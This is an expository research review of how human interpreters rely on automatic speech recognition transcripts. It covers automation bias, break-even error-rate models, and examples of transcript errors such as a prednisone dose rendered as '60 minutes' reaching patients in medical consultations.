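Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they always do in simultaneous interpreting. It also found that both beginners and experts are susceptible, that practice alone does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions do not reliably prevent automation bias.

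The comparison with cockpits is limited because the students could look at their instruments at any time, while an interpreter cannot listen again to a number the speaker said five seconds ago. An error counts as automation bias only if the person had other evidence that the machine was wrong, and the interpreter may no longer have any.

### A bias or a reasonable bet

Following the transcript can be sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. Let p be the chance that the interpreter heard an item correctly and q the chance that the transcript has it right. If the two differ and one of them is right, then

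chance that the transcript is right = q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)].

The formula assumes that the interpreter and the software make mistakes independently. The 94% in the table below matches the 6% error rate that Baumgartner and colleagues measured for numbers in clear, read speech. The other values are illustrations.

| Situation | Interpreter heard correctly (p) | Transcript correct (q) | Transcript right when the two differ |
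|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter heard the item clearly | 99% | 94% | 14% |
| Interpreter is unsure, software is not affected | 70% | 94% | 87% |
| Poor audio affects both | 70% | 60% | 39% |

An interpreter who heard a number clearly should trust their ears, and following a transcript that differs would be automation bias. An interpreter who is unsure should usually follow the transcript, unless the audio was also poor for the software. Interpreters can easily misjudge that exception, because they know the transcript is usually right but not how accurate it is when the audio is noisy. Even when the transcript is probably right, relying on it for a dose may be unacceptable if the interpreter could ask the doctor to repeat it.

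Checking everything takes effort, and people who rarely check are not necessarily complacent if the machine rarely makes mistakes. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that people are complacent only if they check less often than an ideal observer would, given the machine's failure rate.

*The function of ASR-generated live transcription in simultaneous interpreting* (Wang, Wang and Yuan, 2025) uses Kilian Seeber's model to estimate how demanding it is to check a transcript. The model adds up the mental resources a task needs and the competition between them. Ordinary simultaneous interpreting has a demand score of 9, compared with 13.2 for listening, reading and interpreting at once, and 8.8 for translating from the transcript without listening. These scores come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of interpreters' effort. But they suggest why an overloaded interpreter might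 stop comparing the speech with the transcript, and that ignoring the speaker would then be the easiest option.

### Fast speech

Reading a full transcript takes up more of an interpreter's time when the speaker talks fast. At 250 words a minute, which is within Seeber and Amos's range for silent reading, an interpreter needs 24 seconds to read each minute of a speech given at 100 words a minute, and 38 seconds at 160. The interpreter is also listening and talking during that minute, so faster speech leaves less attention for comparing the text with what the speaker says.

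In 2020, Yang, Li and Lei tested trainees who interpreted fast speeches into their second language with the text in front of them. *From sight to insight* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75% of the trainees relied mainly on the text and 25% mainly on the sound. The experiment used only fast speeches, so the trainees might have relied on the text just as much in slow ones.

The 2025 experiment by Yang, Li and Lei varied the speed of the speech. When the speech was fast, interpreters looked at a word sooner after hearing it. This could make it easier to check the text against the sound, because their memory of the sound was more recent, though more words may have followed it in each second. Faster speech could also make checking harder because it leaves less time. The text in that experiment matched the speech, so the results do not show whether interpreters copy more errors at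 higher speeds.

### Unfamiliar accents

An unfamiliar accent can make both the speaker harder to understand and the transcript less accurate. Yu and Shao (2025), in *Does automatic speech recognition help in consecutive interpreting that involves varying accents?*, tested this with 24 graduate interpreting students in China and analysed results from 23. Each student interpreted four short English speeches into Chinese after the speaker had finished. A Brazilian with a Portuguese accent gave two and an American gave the other two. For one speech by each speaker, the students could read a transcript from Otter.ai, a commercial recogniser. They had practised with such transcripts in five two-hour sessions.

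With both speakers, the transcript made the students' interpretations more faithful to the speech, but the students spoke more slowly and paused more often. Their Chinese also became less grammatical or natural, but only with the Brazilian speaker. Yu and Shao think the students relied more heavily on the transcript of the accented speech and translated its English wording too literally. They observed that some students stopped taking notes when they considered the transcript accurate enough.

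This is indirect evidence of over-reliance, because Yu and Shao did not track the students' eye movements or count how many transcript errors they repeated. The drop in language quality was barely statistically significant and was one of several outcomes they tested, so it could be due to chance. The accent may also have been too mild for a strong test, since it did not significantly lower the students' performance.

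The transcripts of the Brazilian's speeches had word error rates of 5.76% and 2.95%, compared with 2.09% and 1.64% for the American's, so the average was more than twice as high for the accented speaker. If interpreters do rely more on the text when they struggle with an accent, they rely on it more when it is less accurate. But most of the errors in the worst transcript were harmless, as 12 of the 19 involved small grammatical words such as articles and prepositions.

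### Delay that grows from sentence to sentence

Guo and colleagues recorded how far 27 students in Macao fell behind the speaker while interpreting with live captions. The students, who had little experience of simultaneous interpreting, interpreted a four-minute Chinese speech into English, with the speaker on the left of the screen and captions on the right. The captions had a word error rate of 2.99% and appeared about 1.1 seconds after the speaker said the words.

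On average, the students began to interpret a sentence 12.2 seconds after the speaker began it. Guo and colleagues split the speech into three parts of ten sentences, and the delay grew by about 1.7 seconds with each sentence in a part. Their statistical model implies a delay of roughly 6 seconds at the first sentence and 19 at the tenth. The students could finish interpreting each part before they started the next, so they had chances to catch up that a real speaker might not give them.

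Guo and colleagues did not test interpreting without captions, so their results do not show that the captions caused the delay. Other researchers they cite found average delays of about three seconds and of five to seven seconds in Chinese–English interpreting, but with different speeches and interpreters. However, some students said in interviews that seeing the complete text made them feel pressure to include more of it, and that they sometimes fell further behind as a result.

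The eye-tracking data indicate when transcript errors could enter the students' interpretation. In about 74% of cases, the students looked at a sentence in the transcript before they began to interpret it. On average, they first looked at it 7.9 seconds before speaking, roughly four seconds after hearing its beginning. An interpreter who reads the text that early could still compare it with what they heard, but one who returns to it just before speaking, 12 or even 19 seconds after the speaker, probably remembers little of how a number sounded.

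### Reading is exposure, not copying

For the 23 students with usable eye-tracking data, Guo and colleagues found that 85% of the time spent looking at either the speaker or the captions went to the captions. The students estimated that they gave 54% of their attention to the text and the rest to the sound. A student can look at the captions while listening closely, so the difference between these percentages doesn't establish a gap between self-report and behaviour like the one in the medical pilot by Tan and colleagues.

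Heavy reading exposes interpreters to transcript errors but does not itself show that they copy them. The share of wrong items that reach the listener as copies is

share of wrong items read × share of those that the interpreter copies.

The share of wrong items in a transcript that an interpreter passes on depends on how many they read and how many of those they copy. An interpreter who reads 85% of the wrong items and copies a tenth of those passes on 8.5% of the total, while one who reads 40% and copies half of those passes on 20%. Guo and colleagues measured looking time, which gives a rough idea of how many wrong items interpreters read, but did not report how many of those they copied.

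Some interpreters read the transcript to check their understanding. When Su and Li tested professionals interpreting from English into Chinese, those who looked longer at the machine-generated Chinese subtitles tended to interpret more accurately. One described comparing the English speech with the subtitles to confirm that they had understood it. But the subtitles were 98% accurate, so copying them would usually have raised accuracy too. Eye tracking alone cannot distinguish checking from copying, because both involve looking at the text.

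### When the transcript replaces notes

Consecutive interpreters can translate the transcript like a written document instead of working from memory and notes. Sight-Terp, a tablet tool that Cihan Ünlü developed, supports this by showing a numbered transcript beside a machine translation and highlighting names and numbers.

*Enhancing consecutive interpreting with ASR* (Ünlü and Doğan, 2024) tested Sight-Terp with 12 undergraduates in Istanbul, who interpreted from English into Turkish. On each of two topics, the students interpreted one speech with pen and paper and then another with Sight-Terp. They did not take notes while using the tool.

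| Topic | Content correct with notes | Content correct with Sight-Terp | Word error rate of the transcript | Hesitations and similar disruptions, notes → tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes in Japan | 55.4% | 87.1% | 9.7% | 132 → 214 |
| Violence against women | 54.2% | 90.1% | 7.4% | 156 → 204 |

All 12 students were more accurate with the tool. They always used it second, after hearing one speech on the topic, which may explain part of the gain. General practice probably explains little, because their scores with notes did not improve from the first topic to the second.

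The wording of the interpretations closely resembled the transcript, so the students were evidently translating from it. Ünlü and Doğan did not report how often they also translated its mistakes. Ünlü divided the two speeches into 127 and 125 units of meaning, and the students lost or changed about 16 and 12 of these on average. If the accuracy scoring caught every false statement, these averages are an upper limit on the number of units with copied errors. The transcript also had 60 of 62 names, numbers and similar items right, so the students had few chances to copy errors in these items, which matter most.

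An interpreter who stops taking notes loses a second record of what the speaker said. Notes can be wrong too, but they come from the interpreter's own hearing, so they are unlikely to repeat all of the software's mistakes. If a doctor says "fifteen" and the transcript shows "fifty", a "15" in the notes can help the interpreter catch the error even after forgetting what the doctor said.

Chen and Kruger (2023), in *The effectiveness of computer-assisted interpreting*, proposed a method that keeps the interpreter more involved. The interpreter repeats the speech in the same language into speech recognition software, which passes its transcript to a machine translation system. Afterwards, the interpreter interprets the speech with the transcript and its translation in view. Six students trained in this method paused less, had a lower mental load and interpreted more accurately with it than in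 ordinary consecutive interpreting, although the benefits depended on the language direction.

When interpreters repeat the speech, they can catch errors early because the text appears while the words are still fresh in memory. In a later eye-tracking study that Su and Li describe, Chen and Kruger found that interpreters who paid more attention to the recogniser's text at this stage repeated the speech better. But the method adds a new risk. If the interpreter mishears "fifteen" and repeats "fifty", the software may transcribe "fifty" correctly, and the text will seem to confirm the mistake.

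While interpreting, participants in the later study spent 64% of their viewing time on the machine translation when working into their second language and 48% when working into their first. Recognition errors are harder to notice there than in the transcript. In the Istanbul questionnaire, some students said they felt more fluent using the machine translation once they were reasonably sure it was accurate, while others were uncomfortable reading it aloud and preferred the transcript.

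### Experience

Professional interpreters also follow the text when it is wrong. Chmiel and colleagues gave experienced conference interpreters text that deliberately differed from the speech in places. Guo and colleagues report that accuracy was 90% when the text matched the speech and 25% when it did not. This suggests that only the spoken version counted as correct, since otherwise the interpreters must have left out or garbled three quarters of the mismatched items, which is unlikely. If so, they copied at most 75% of the wrong items, and probably a large share. Guo and colleagues add that the experiment involved challenging accents, which would have made it more reasonable to rely on the text.

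Experience may still help interpreters check the transcript against the speech. In the 2025 experiment by Yang, Li and Lei, professionals stayed closer to the speaker than trainees did at every speed, so they had a more recent memory of the sound. Guo and colleagues report that Zou, Carl and Feng divided the professionals in their 2022 experiment into those who mainly listened, those who mainly read and those who balanced the two. The readers were more accurate and the listeners more fluent. If the transcript contained many errors, the listeners could be more accurate than the readers.

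The professionals in Su and Li's experiment spent 38.5% of their viewing time on captions, while the students in Macao spent 85%. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of experience, because the professionals also had slides and translated subtitles to look at. A fair comparison would give both groups the same speech and the same faulty transcript, and count the copied errors.

### What users notice

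Wang and colleagues interviewed 13 trainees who had access to Zoom's live transcript in an experiment that Yuan and Wang reported in 2023. Nine found the transcript helpful, three found it disruptive and one chose not to use it. Seven felt that interpreting was harder with the transcript, although their error rates for numbers and terms were lower.

Of the trainees who found the transcript helpful, 40% turned to it when they had trouble hearing the speaker, another 40% translated all of it, and 20% used it only as a prompt. One trainee began by translating the text without listening. Another tried to divide attention equally between sound and text but drifted towards the text. With so few people, the percentages are only a rough guide, but they suggest two reasons trainees might copy errors. Those who read an item because they could not hear it cannot check the transcript against the speech,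 while those who translate everything may not be listening for errors.

Some trainees said the transcript felt reliable because they saw important terms and numbers appear in it. They were right about the numbers, which Zoom had transcribed correctly, but the same impression could mislead them when a transcript contains errors.

Wang and colleagues don't say specifically whether the trainees noticed transcript errors. In another study, the Istanbul students mentioned minor errors and wanted a way to correct the machine translation as they worked. Students in Macao worried that mistakes in transcribing accented speech could mislead them. None of the students Yu and Shao tested reported a problem with the transcripts, although one transcript contained 19 errors. They may have considered the errors trivial or not noticed them.

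Interviews are more useful for learning how people divide their attention. Of the 27 students in Macao, 19 said they did this automatically and eight said it was a deliberate strategy. One of the eight had found the captions distracting during practice and decided to avoid them, and eye tracking showed that this student spent only 2.5% of the viewing time on them.

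## Whether an imperfect transcript still reduces total errors

Interpreters make many errors without a transcript, so one that sometimes misleads them can still improve their output if it prevents more errors than it causes.

### Subtitles with a known share of errors

Li and Chmiel (2024) tested this most directly by asking 23 professional simultaneous interpreters to interpret a recorded speech without subtitles and with subtitles that were 100%, 95%, 90% or 80% precise. The subtitles were in the speaker's language, and the interpreters worked into their first language. Su and Li describe the subtitles as simulated, meaning the researchers set the error rate themselves.

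According to Su and Li, the interpreters rendered names, numbers and other key words more accurately with subtitles than without, at every level of subtitle precision. Even subtitles with about a fifth of the text wrong therefore did more good than harm. Li and Chmiel still recommend a precision of at least 90%. This is compatible with Su and Li's result because, as the error rate rises, the benefit can start to shrink long before it disappears.

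The 80% result covers all words, so it does not show that interpreters can cope when one number in five is wrong. If a 1,000-word speech contains 50 numbers, names and terms, 80% precision means that 200 words are wrong. Those could all be words such as "the" and "of", or they could include all 50 of the important items. Guo and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Li and Fan in which five professionals using YouTube's automatic captions looked most at numbers, then at rare words and names, and hardly at all at common words. Interpreters are therefore most likely to read the errors in numbers.

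Li and Chmiel also measured mental effort, using a questionnaire and electrodes on the scalp. The electrodes recorded theta waves, a slow brain rhythm that usually gets stronger as a task gets harder. The researchers had expected subtitles to increase effort. The brain recordings showed a decrease instead, but the interpreters' own ratings did not.

Su and Li report that theta activity was significantly lower with 100% and 80% accurate subtitles than with none. It is hard to see why 80% accurate subtitles would reduce effort if 90% accurate ones did not. With 23 participants, the result may be due to chance. Or interpreters may have stopped comparing the least accurate subtitles with the speech, which would save effort. Lower effort therefore does not prove that they handled the errors well.

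### Transcripts from real speech recognition

In *Assessing the impact of automatic speech recognition on remote simultaneous interpreting performance* (2023), Rodríguez González, Saeed and colleagues tested 16 professional interpreters with and without a full live transcript. The interpreters worked from English into Spanish or French on a mock-up of an online interpreting platform. Each interpreted four speeches of about five minutes from a European Parliament debate on climate policy. Two speeches were dense in vocabulary and two were fast, at more than 140 words a minute. Interpreters had the transcript for one speech of each kind.

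| Type of error | Without transcript | With transcript | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 547 | 452 | −17% |
| Substitution | 324 | 182 | −44% |
| Grammar | 88 | 36 | −59% |
| Addition | 28 | 16 | −43% |
| Style, including hesitations | 44 | 59 | +34% |
| All errors | 1,031 | 745 | −28% |

An interpreter who copies a wrong number or name from the screen usually makes a substitution. Substitutions fell by almost half, so copying cannot have cancelled out the benefit. The 182 substitutions that remained came from 32 interpretations, an average of fewer than six each, and that total is roughly the upper limit for copied errors. Rodríguez González and colleagues describe the transcripts as accurate, which left the interpreters few errors to copy, so the real number is probably much lower.

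The errors did not become more serious on average. The researchers weighted each error on the NTR scale, and the mean deduction was about 0.38 points both with and without the transcript. There could still have been a few more critical errors with the transcript, since many minor ones would offset them in the average.

The interpreters always worked without the transcript first, so practice may have improved their performance on the second pair of speeches and tiredness may have worsened it. Differences between the speeches are a less likely explanation, since half the interpreters had the transcript for one speech of each pair and the other half had it for the other speech.

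The increase in style errors was small. If all 15 extra errors were minor, they added less than four penalty points, compared with a total reduction of about 107. Rodríguez González and colleagues suggest that the interpreters' lack of training with the display, or the amount of text on it, may explain the increase. Cheung and Li found a similar trade-off among students in 2022. Tan and colleagues report that captions made those students more accurate but less fluent. Cheung and Li thought the captions hurt fluency because they appeared one line at a time, and expected complete sentences to work better.

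The gain also depends on the speech. In the experiment with professionals, the transcript cut the NTR deductions by 38% for dense speeches but only 20% for fast ones. Omissions in the fast speeches fell by just 9%. In another experiment, with students, live captions by contrast helped significantly as the speech got faster but made no notable difference at a slower speed. Fast speech causes more errors that a transcript could prevent, but it also leaves less time to read. Which effect is stronger may depend on the interpreter's skill and on how fast the speech is.

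Guo and other researchers compared captions with better texts in a 2025 article in the journal *Meta*. They had 27 trainees interpret from sound alone, with live captions, and with a prepared text, and also translate a text at sight. The trainees performed better with captions than with sound alone, but worse than with a prepared text or when translating at sight.

Recognition errors may explain part of the gap between captions and a prepared text, but captions also appear later than a prepared text, which is available from the start. Sight translation also differs because the translator doesn't have to keep up with a speaker. Its good result shows that trainees can do well from a correct text alone, but with a faulty text they would have no speech to check it against.

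The researchers also scored how the trainees handled the points where the recogniser had made a mistake. This is a better test for harm than a score for the whole speech, which can rise even if most of those points are interpreted wrongly. The researchers report both benefits and difficulties. The trainees are probably the ones Guo and colleagues studied in Macao. If the captions were also the same, the word error rate was only 2.99% in a speech of 720 Chinese characters. That is about 20 mistakes, and probably only a few of them affected a name or number.

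### The break-even error rate

A simple model shows how many errors a transcript can contain before it stops helping. It uses four rates:

- e is the share of items that are wrong on the screen.
- b is the interpreters' error rate without a screen.
- s is their error rate on items that the screen shows correctly.
- r is their error rate on items that the screen shows wrongly.

The last rate includes omissions and wrong guesses as well as copied errors, so it is at least as high as the reproduction rate. The interpreters' overall error rate with the screen is

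aided error rate = (1 − e) × s + e × r.

The screen stops helping when this rate equals b, which happens when

e = (b − s) / (r − s).

In the number experiment by Desmet and colleagues, b was 43.5% and s was 13.5%. Defrancq and Fantinuoli measured a precision of 96% for a live recogniser, which gives an e of 4%. In the worst case, interpreters get every wrongly displayed number wrong, so r is 100%. The aided error rate is then

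0.96 × 13.5% + 0.04 × 100% = 17.0%.

Interpreters would make far fewer errors with the display than without it. Nearly a quarter of the remaining errors (4 out of 17) would come from the machine. The display would stop helping only when about 35% of the numbers on it were wrong. Since the inputs come from different studies, with different speeches and displays, these results only illustrate how the model works.

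The machine gets 4 of every 100 numbers wrong. If human and machine errors are independent, interpreters would have got 1.7 of those 4 wrong without the display, so it adds about 2.3 errors per 100 numbers and prevents about 29.

Interpreters probably do better than the worst case. In the experiment by Chmiel and colleagues, interpreters were 25% accurate on mismatched items, which puts r at about 75% if only the spoken version counted as correct. In the live test by Pisani and Fantinuoli, 18.6% of the displayed numbers were wrong and the interpreters' error rate was 14.8%, so r was at most about 80% if the tool displayed nearly all the numbers in the speech.

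| Error rate when the screen is wrong (r) | Aided error rate at e = 4% | Break-even share of wrong items |
|---|---|---|
| 43.5%, as without a screen | 14.7% | 100% |
| 50% | 15.0% | 82% |
| 75% | 16.0% | 49% |
| 100% | 17.0% | 35% |

When the recogniser gets only 4% of the items wrong, the rate at which interpreters follow those wrong items (r) has little effect on the total error rate. A study that measures only the total error rate with a good recogniser therefore provides almost no evidence about r.

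Figures from a single experiment give a similar result. In Defrancq and Fantinuoli's test, the interpreters' error rate fell from 32.3% without the transcript to 9.8% with it. If they got all the wrongly displayed numbers wrong, s must have been about 6%, and the break-even point is 28%.

### Skilled interpreters and bad recordings

Better interpreters have less to gain from a transcript, so fewer errors in it are enough to make it harmful. Suppose an interpreter gets 18% of numbers wrong, the rate that Desmet and colleagues cite for recordings from the European Parliament, and a correct display would halve this to 9%. The transcript would then break even at an error rate of 10% in the worst case, or 22% if r is 50%.

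Some recognisers exceed those limits, such as the voice agents that got 13% of amounts of money wrong and the small models that got 19–34% of medical terms wrong in accented English. The example uses error rates for numbers, so it provides little direct evidence about terms, but it shows that a transcript that helps a student could increase the errors of an experienced professional. The number experiments mainly tested students, and most had high error rates, which make the tools look safer than they may be for such a professional.

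In *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions*, Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy varied widely between companies' systems and between individual recordings. Live recognition was significantly less accurate than recognition of complete recordings.

Even when the average error rate is low, a single session can have many errors. If nine of ten meetings with equally many numbers had a perfect display and the tenth had 40% of its numbers wrong, the average would again be 4%, and in the worst case interpreters would again get 17% of all the numbers wrong. In the tenth meeting, however, they would then get 48% wrong, more than the 43.5% they would have got wrong without the display. If poor sound caused the recognition errors, the interpreters would also have done worse than usual by ear, so the display might still have helped. If the cause affected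 only the software, as a wrong language setting would, the display would have increased their errors.

The model also treats s and r as fixed, although interpreters may change how they use a screen after seeing it make mistakes. They might then copy fewer errors but also use less of the correct output. Su and Li note that in Defrancq and Fantinuoli's test, interpreters were most accurate on numbers when they visibly turned to the transcript. Interpreters who stop looking lose that advantage. Desmet and colleagues measured s with a display that was never wrong, so their students had no reason to distrust it. With a faulty display, s may be higher than 13.5%.

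### Fewer errors but more false numbers

A total error count gives a missing number and a false one the same weight. When interpreters worked without a display, most of the errors that Desmet and colleagues recorded were omissions or rounded numbers, whereas an interpreter who copies a wrong number from a screen produces a precise but false figure.

The next table separates the two kinds of error. The first two rows show what Desmet and colleagues found for 400 numbers in each condition. The other rows use the same rates but assume some of the displayed numbers are wrong and interpreters copy them all. The 6% is the error rate Baumgartner and colleagues measured for numbers in clear, read English.

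| Display | All errors | Left out or rounded | Other errors, mostly false numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 145 | 29 |
| Always right | 54 | 43 | 11 |
| 4% wrong, all copied | 68 | 41 | 27 |
| 6% wrong, all copied | 75 | 40 | 34 |

If 6% of the numbers in the on-screen transcript were wrong, interpreters would make fewer than half as many errors as without the transcript, but their listeners would hear more false numbers. The transcript would reduce total errors until 35% of its numbers were wrong, but it would start to increase false numbers at about 4.6%. That second threshold rises to 9.5% if interpreters copy only half of the wrong numbers. These percentages are based on ten students and small counts, so the difference between them matters more than their exact values.

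Weighting errors by severity gives a result in between. If the NTR scale deducts 1 point for a false number, 0.5 for an omission and 0.25 for a rounded number, the break-even point is about 16% in the worst case. An NTR score, like a simple error count, could therefore improve even as false numbers increase.

Listeners can sometimes repair an omission. If they hear that sales "rose considerably", they know the figure is missing and can ask for it or look it up. They have no reason to ask about a false figure, and the interpreter may not notice the error either, because the spoken number matches the one on the screen.

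The break-even point that matters depends on what the listener needs. An audience following a conference speech full of statistics may be better off with many more correct figures, even if a few more are false. A patient about to take a medicine has reason to ask again if the interpreter leaves out the dose, but may not if the interpreter gives a wrong one.

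## Errors traced through medical consultations

A small pilot study by Tan, Orăsan and Braun at the University of Surrey shows what happened to a wrong dose in a medical consultation. Four trainees interpreted scripted video consultations about kidney disease. For eight sentences, the paper gives the doctor's words, anything the screen showed, and what the trainee told the patient in Chinese.

### Four displays and their scores

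The trainees interpreted consecutively, in short turns, and used each of four displays in random order. The researchers used the NTR model to score the interpretations from English into Chinese. The last column converts the mean scores into penalty points.

| Display | What the trainee saw | Mean NTR score | Points lost per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speech recognition | Only the video call | 96.60% | 34 |
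| Terms and numbers | Numbers, and terms with their Chinese equivalents | 97.12% | 29 |
| Full transcript | All the recognised text, with Chinese equivalents for terms | 98.80% | 12 |
| Summary | Bullet points that ChatGPT wrote from the transcript, with Chinese equivalents | 98.72% | 13 |

The English transcripts had word error rates of 15–20%, much higher than in most of the conference experiments. Scores still rose by about two percentage points with the full transcript or the summary. The averages for both passed the 98% threshold for acceptable subtitles, but the other two averages did not.

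With four participants, the study had little statistical power, so a real difference could easily go undetected and a chance difference could easily look real. If two displays were equally good, all four trainees would still do better with the first by chance one time in 16, and four displays allow six such comparisons. The small gain from displaying terms and numbers is therefore weak evidence that this display doesn't help.

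Tan and colleagues did not let the trainees take notes, because looking down at a notepad would have disturbed the eye tracking. Consecutive interpreters normally depend on notes, so the ban probably lowered the scores without speech recognition and made the transcript look more useful than it would be in a clinic. It may also have made the display of terms and numbers less helpful, because the trainees had to remember everything else. They also had no notes of their own to check the screen against.

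The scripts were also easier than real consultations for both the trainees and the recogniser, because nobody interrupted or talked over anyone else.

### From the doctor's words to the patient

Four of the printed examples come from the full-transcript display. The last column of the table is an English translation of what the trainee said in Chinese.

| What the doctor said | What the transcript showed | What the patient heard |
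|---|---|---|
| Prednisone "at 60 mg daily" | "at 60 minutes daily" | "for about 60 minutes per day" |
| "you don't have oedema" | "you don't have." | "you don't have allergies" |
| "congestive heart failure and ischemic heart disease" | "congested portfolio and ischemic heart disease" | "you did some checks", then ischaemic heart disease |
| Diabetes "has not been well controlled" | The same words | Diabetes "has been well controlled" |

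In the first example, the doctor was prescribing a high dose of prednisone, a steroid, to reduce inflammation. The transcript had only one wrong word in a 19-word sentence. It showed the correct Chinese for "corticosteroids" and "prednisone" just before the error, which may have made the rest of the sentence look reliable. The trainee hesitated over both drug terms and then said "about 60 minutes". The difficulty with the terms may have left little attention for the unit. The "about" might be a sign of doubt or just a filler.

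A patient would probably realise that taking a tablet for an hour a day makes no sense, and could ask what the doctor meant. If the transcript had shown "16 mg", the patient would have had no such reason to suspect an error.

Oedema is swelling caused by trapped fluid, which doctors look for in patients with kidney or heart disease. The transcript left the word out and put a full stop after "have", which left a visible gap. The trainee guessed that the missing word was about allergies, perhaps because "you don't have" needs an object and allergies often come up in consultations. The patient then heard a reassurance that the doctor had never given. A patient with a drug allergy might be puzzled, but one who had never been tested might believe it.

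The speech recognition software turned "congestive heart failure" into "congested portfolio". The trainee did not copy this phrase, which makes no sense as a diagnosis, but did not recover the correct term either. The screen also showed no Chinese equivalent, presumably because the software could not match the garbled words to a term. The trainee told the patient about "some checks" and went on to the second diagnosis, whose Chinese name was on the screen. The patient never heard about the heart failure.

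In the diabetes example, the trainee dropped a "not" that was in the transcript and told the patient that well-controlled diabetes could be causing the symptoms. No wrong word in the transcript explains this mistake. The transcript had "contributed" for "contributing" later in the sentence, but that error was harmless.

One of the three serious errors was copied, but Tan and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate types of error, so that proportion cannot be used to estimate how often interpreters copy serious errors.

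### Correct numbers without their meaning

Even when the display of terms and numbers was accurate, the patient could still learn very little. In one consultation, the doctor said that serum creatinine had decreased to 1.6 and urea had improved to 50, down from 70. Both are waste products that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, so this was good news. The screen showed the Chinese for the two terms, followed by 1.6, 50 and 70.

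The trainee told the patient that "serum creatinine and urea levels" were "1.6, 50 and 70". Every number was correct and in the order shown on the screen. But the patient heard three values for two measurements, with no indication that either had improved or that the 70 was an old result.

Trainees also lost information when they had no display. One dropped the doctor's reference to controlling stomach acidity and said only that something was "very important". The list of numbers therefore doesn't fully explain the missing changes, though it gave the trainee who saw it an easy substitute for the sentence.

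A list of terms also cannot show a negation. In the full transcript, the doctor said that the patient's abdomen was "not tender". The software showed the Chinese for "hurts when touched" beside "tender", which was a correct translation of that word alone. The trainee included the negation, perhaps helped by the surrounding English sentence. If the display had listed only terms, an interpreter who missed the "not" would have seen the symptom without the negation.

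### A summary that repaired the dose

Another trainee used the ChatGPT summary to interpret the prednisone sentence. ChatGPT had corrected "60 minutes" to "60 mg", and the patient heard the right dose. The trainee left out only that this was a high dose.

ChatGPT had only the faulty transcript, not the audio, so it presumably corrected the unit because prednisone is measured in milligrams, not minutes. This kind of repair works when an error is absurd and the context suggests one obvious correction. If the transcript had said "16 mg", the summary would probably have repeated it, because 16 mg is a believable dose. A language model could thus remove the errors that interpreters are most likely to notice while leaving the least noticeable ones.

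The other summary in the paper has a subtler problem. The doctor listed anaemia, diabetic nephropathy (kidney damage from diabetes), high blood pressure, and "a history of myocardial infarction and stroke", where "history" applied to both the heart attack and the stroke. The summary had "History of myocardial infarction" and "Stroke" on separate lines, so the stroke no longer looked like a past event.

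The trainee read the list out almost word for word but left out "history of", so the patient could have understood that the tests had found a heart attack and a stroke. The trainee also shortened "diabetic nephropathy" to "diabetes", although the full Chinese term was on the screen. This omitted the kidney damage, even though the consultation was about kidneys. Tan and colleagues list the shortened term as a mistake but not the missing "history of", so even careful scoring can miss a change that would alarm a patient.

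### What the trainees said about their reliance

In interviews, the trainees said they used the screen selectively, mainly for specialised terms and when they had trouble understanding. Three of the four believed they had relied more on themselves than on speech recognition.

The average penalty fell by almost two thirds with the full transcript, which suggests that the trainees used it more than occasionally. All four also preferred it to the other displays, partly because it reduced the need to listen and analyse.

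The trainees may have described their own reading accurately, despite the copied dose. Someone who consults the text only for difficult terms would look at the prednisone sentence, which contains two of them, and would find "60 minutes" right after the drug name. Selective reading gives interpreters little protection from errors that are next to the words they look up.

Eye movements could show whether the trainees read more than they remembered. Tan and colleagues recorded the eye movements but left the analysis for the next phase of the project. Their later article, *Investigating the role of AI-enabled speech recognition in remote public service interpreting*, reports that the eye-tracking part of the pilot revealed design problems that still needed work. For now, the only evidence against the trainees' own account is their scores and one copied dose.

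### The legal pilot and the missing main study

The same article, published in April 2026, reports that the trainees felt a lower workload with the full transcript and with the summary, which were also the displays with the highest scores. But they may have found the task easier partly because they had stopped checking the text.

In the legal pilot, two professional interpreters worked with and without speech recognition, both simultaneously and consecutively. Their NTR scores were higher with it, especially in consecutive interpreting, where the text has time to appear. They also reported that it somewhat hurt their style and attention. Two people are too few to establish the size of these effects, but the direction matches that of the medical pilot.

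Both pilots belong to doctoral projects that were still in progress when Singureanu, Tan and colleagues presented them to British interpreters in *Pros and Cons of AI and Technology in Interpreting*. Their slides list four legal interpreters, working from English into Chinese or Romanian, but the later article lists two.

Tan and colleagues planned a larger study with interpreters experienced in healthcare. They also intended to compare the recogniser's errors in detail with the interpreters' errors, which is necessary to calculate a reproduction rate. That study does not seem to have appeared yet, and Shiyi Tan's University of Surrey profile page lists only the pilot.

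Some interpreters already use AI tools during assignments, for example to transcribe speech or display keywords. Singureanu and colleagues surveyed interpreters before a course on AI and received 56 usable answers, 24 of them from people who worked in healthcare. Across all settings, 31 of the 56 used such tools. People who sign up for a course on AI are probably keener on it than most interpreters, and their slides don't show how many respondents used a live transcript with patients.

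### Which errors can harm patients

Researchers have recorded real consultations for decades to find out which interpreting errors matter. The recordings show what can go wrong when a detail changes, but not whether interpreters copy errors from a speech recognition transcript, because these interpreters had no live transcript.

The paediatrician Glenn Flores and colleagues analysed 13 Spanish–English consultations in 2003. *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients*, a systematic review, lists some of the errors they considered clinically important:

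- Interpreters left out questions about drug allergies.
- They left out the dose, frequency and duration of antibiotics and rehydration fluids.
- One said to put hydrocortisone cream on the whole body, when the doctor meant only a rash on the face.
- One told a mother to put amoxicillin into her child's ears to treat an ear infection. Amoxicillin is an antibiotic that patients swallow.

Recognition errors could cause some of these mistakes. A transcript that drops "for ten days" leaves out the duration of a treatment, and one that drops "on the face" changes where the cream goes. But an interpreter could make the amoxicillin error even while reading a correctly spelt drug name from a screen. Displays of terms and numbers usually omit how to take a medicine.

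*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* adds that small qualifiers matter, such as whether a pain is "intermittent" or "constant". A doctor who hears the wrong one may order the wrong test or make the wrong diagnosis. "History of" in the kidney consultation was such a qualifier.

If an interpreter gets the patient's answer wrong, the mistake can affect the diagnosis, and the doctor may have no other source, whereas a patient who hears misinterpreted instructions may still have the medicine label to go by. Tan and colleagues scored only what the interpreters said to the patient, so a missed "I'm allergic to penicillin" would not have changed their results.

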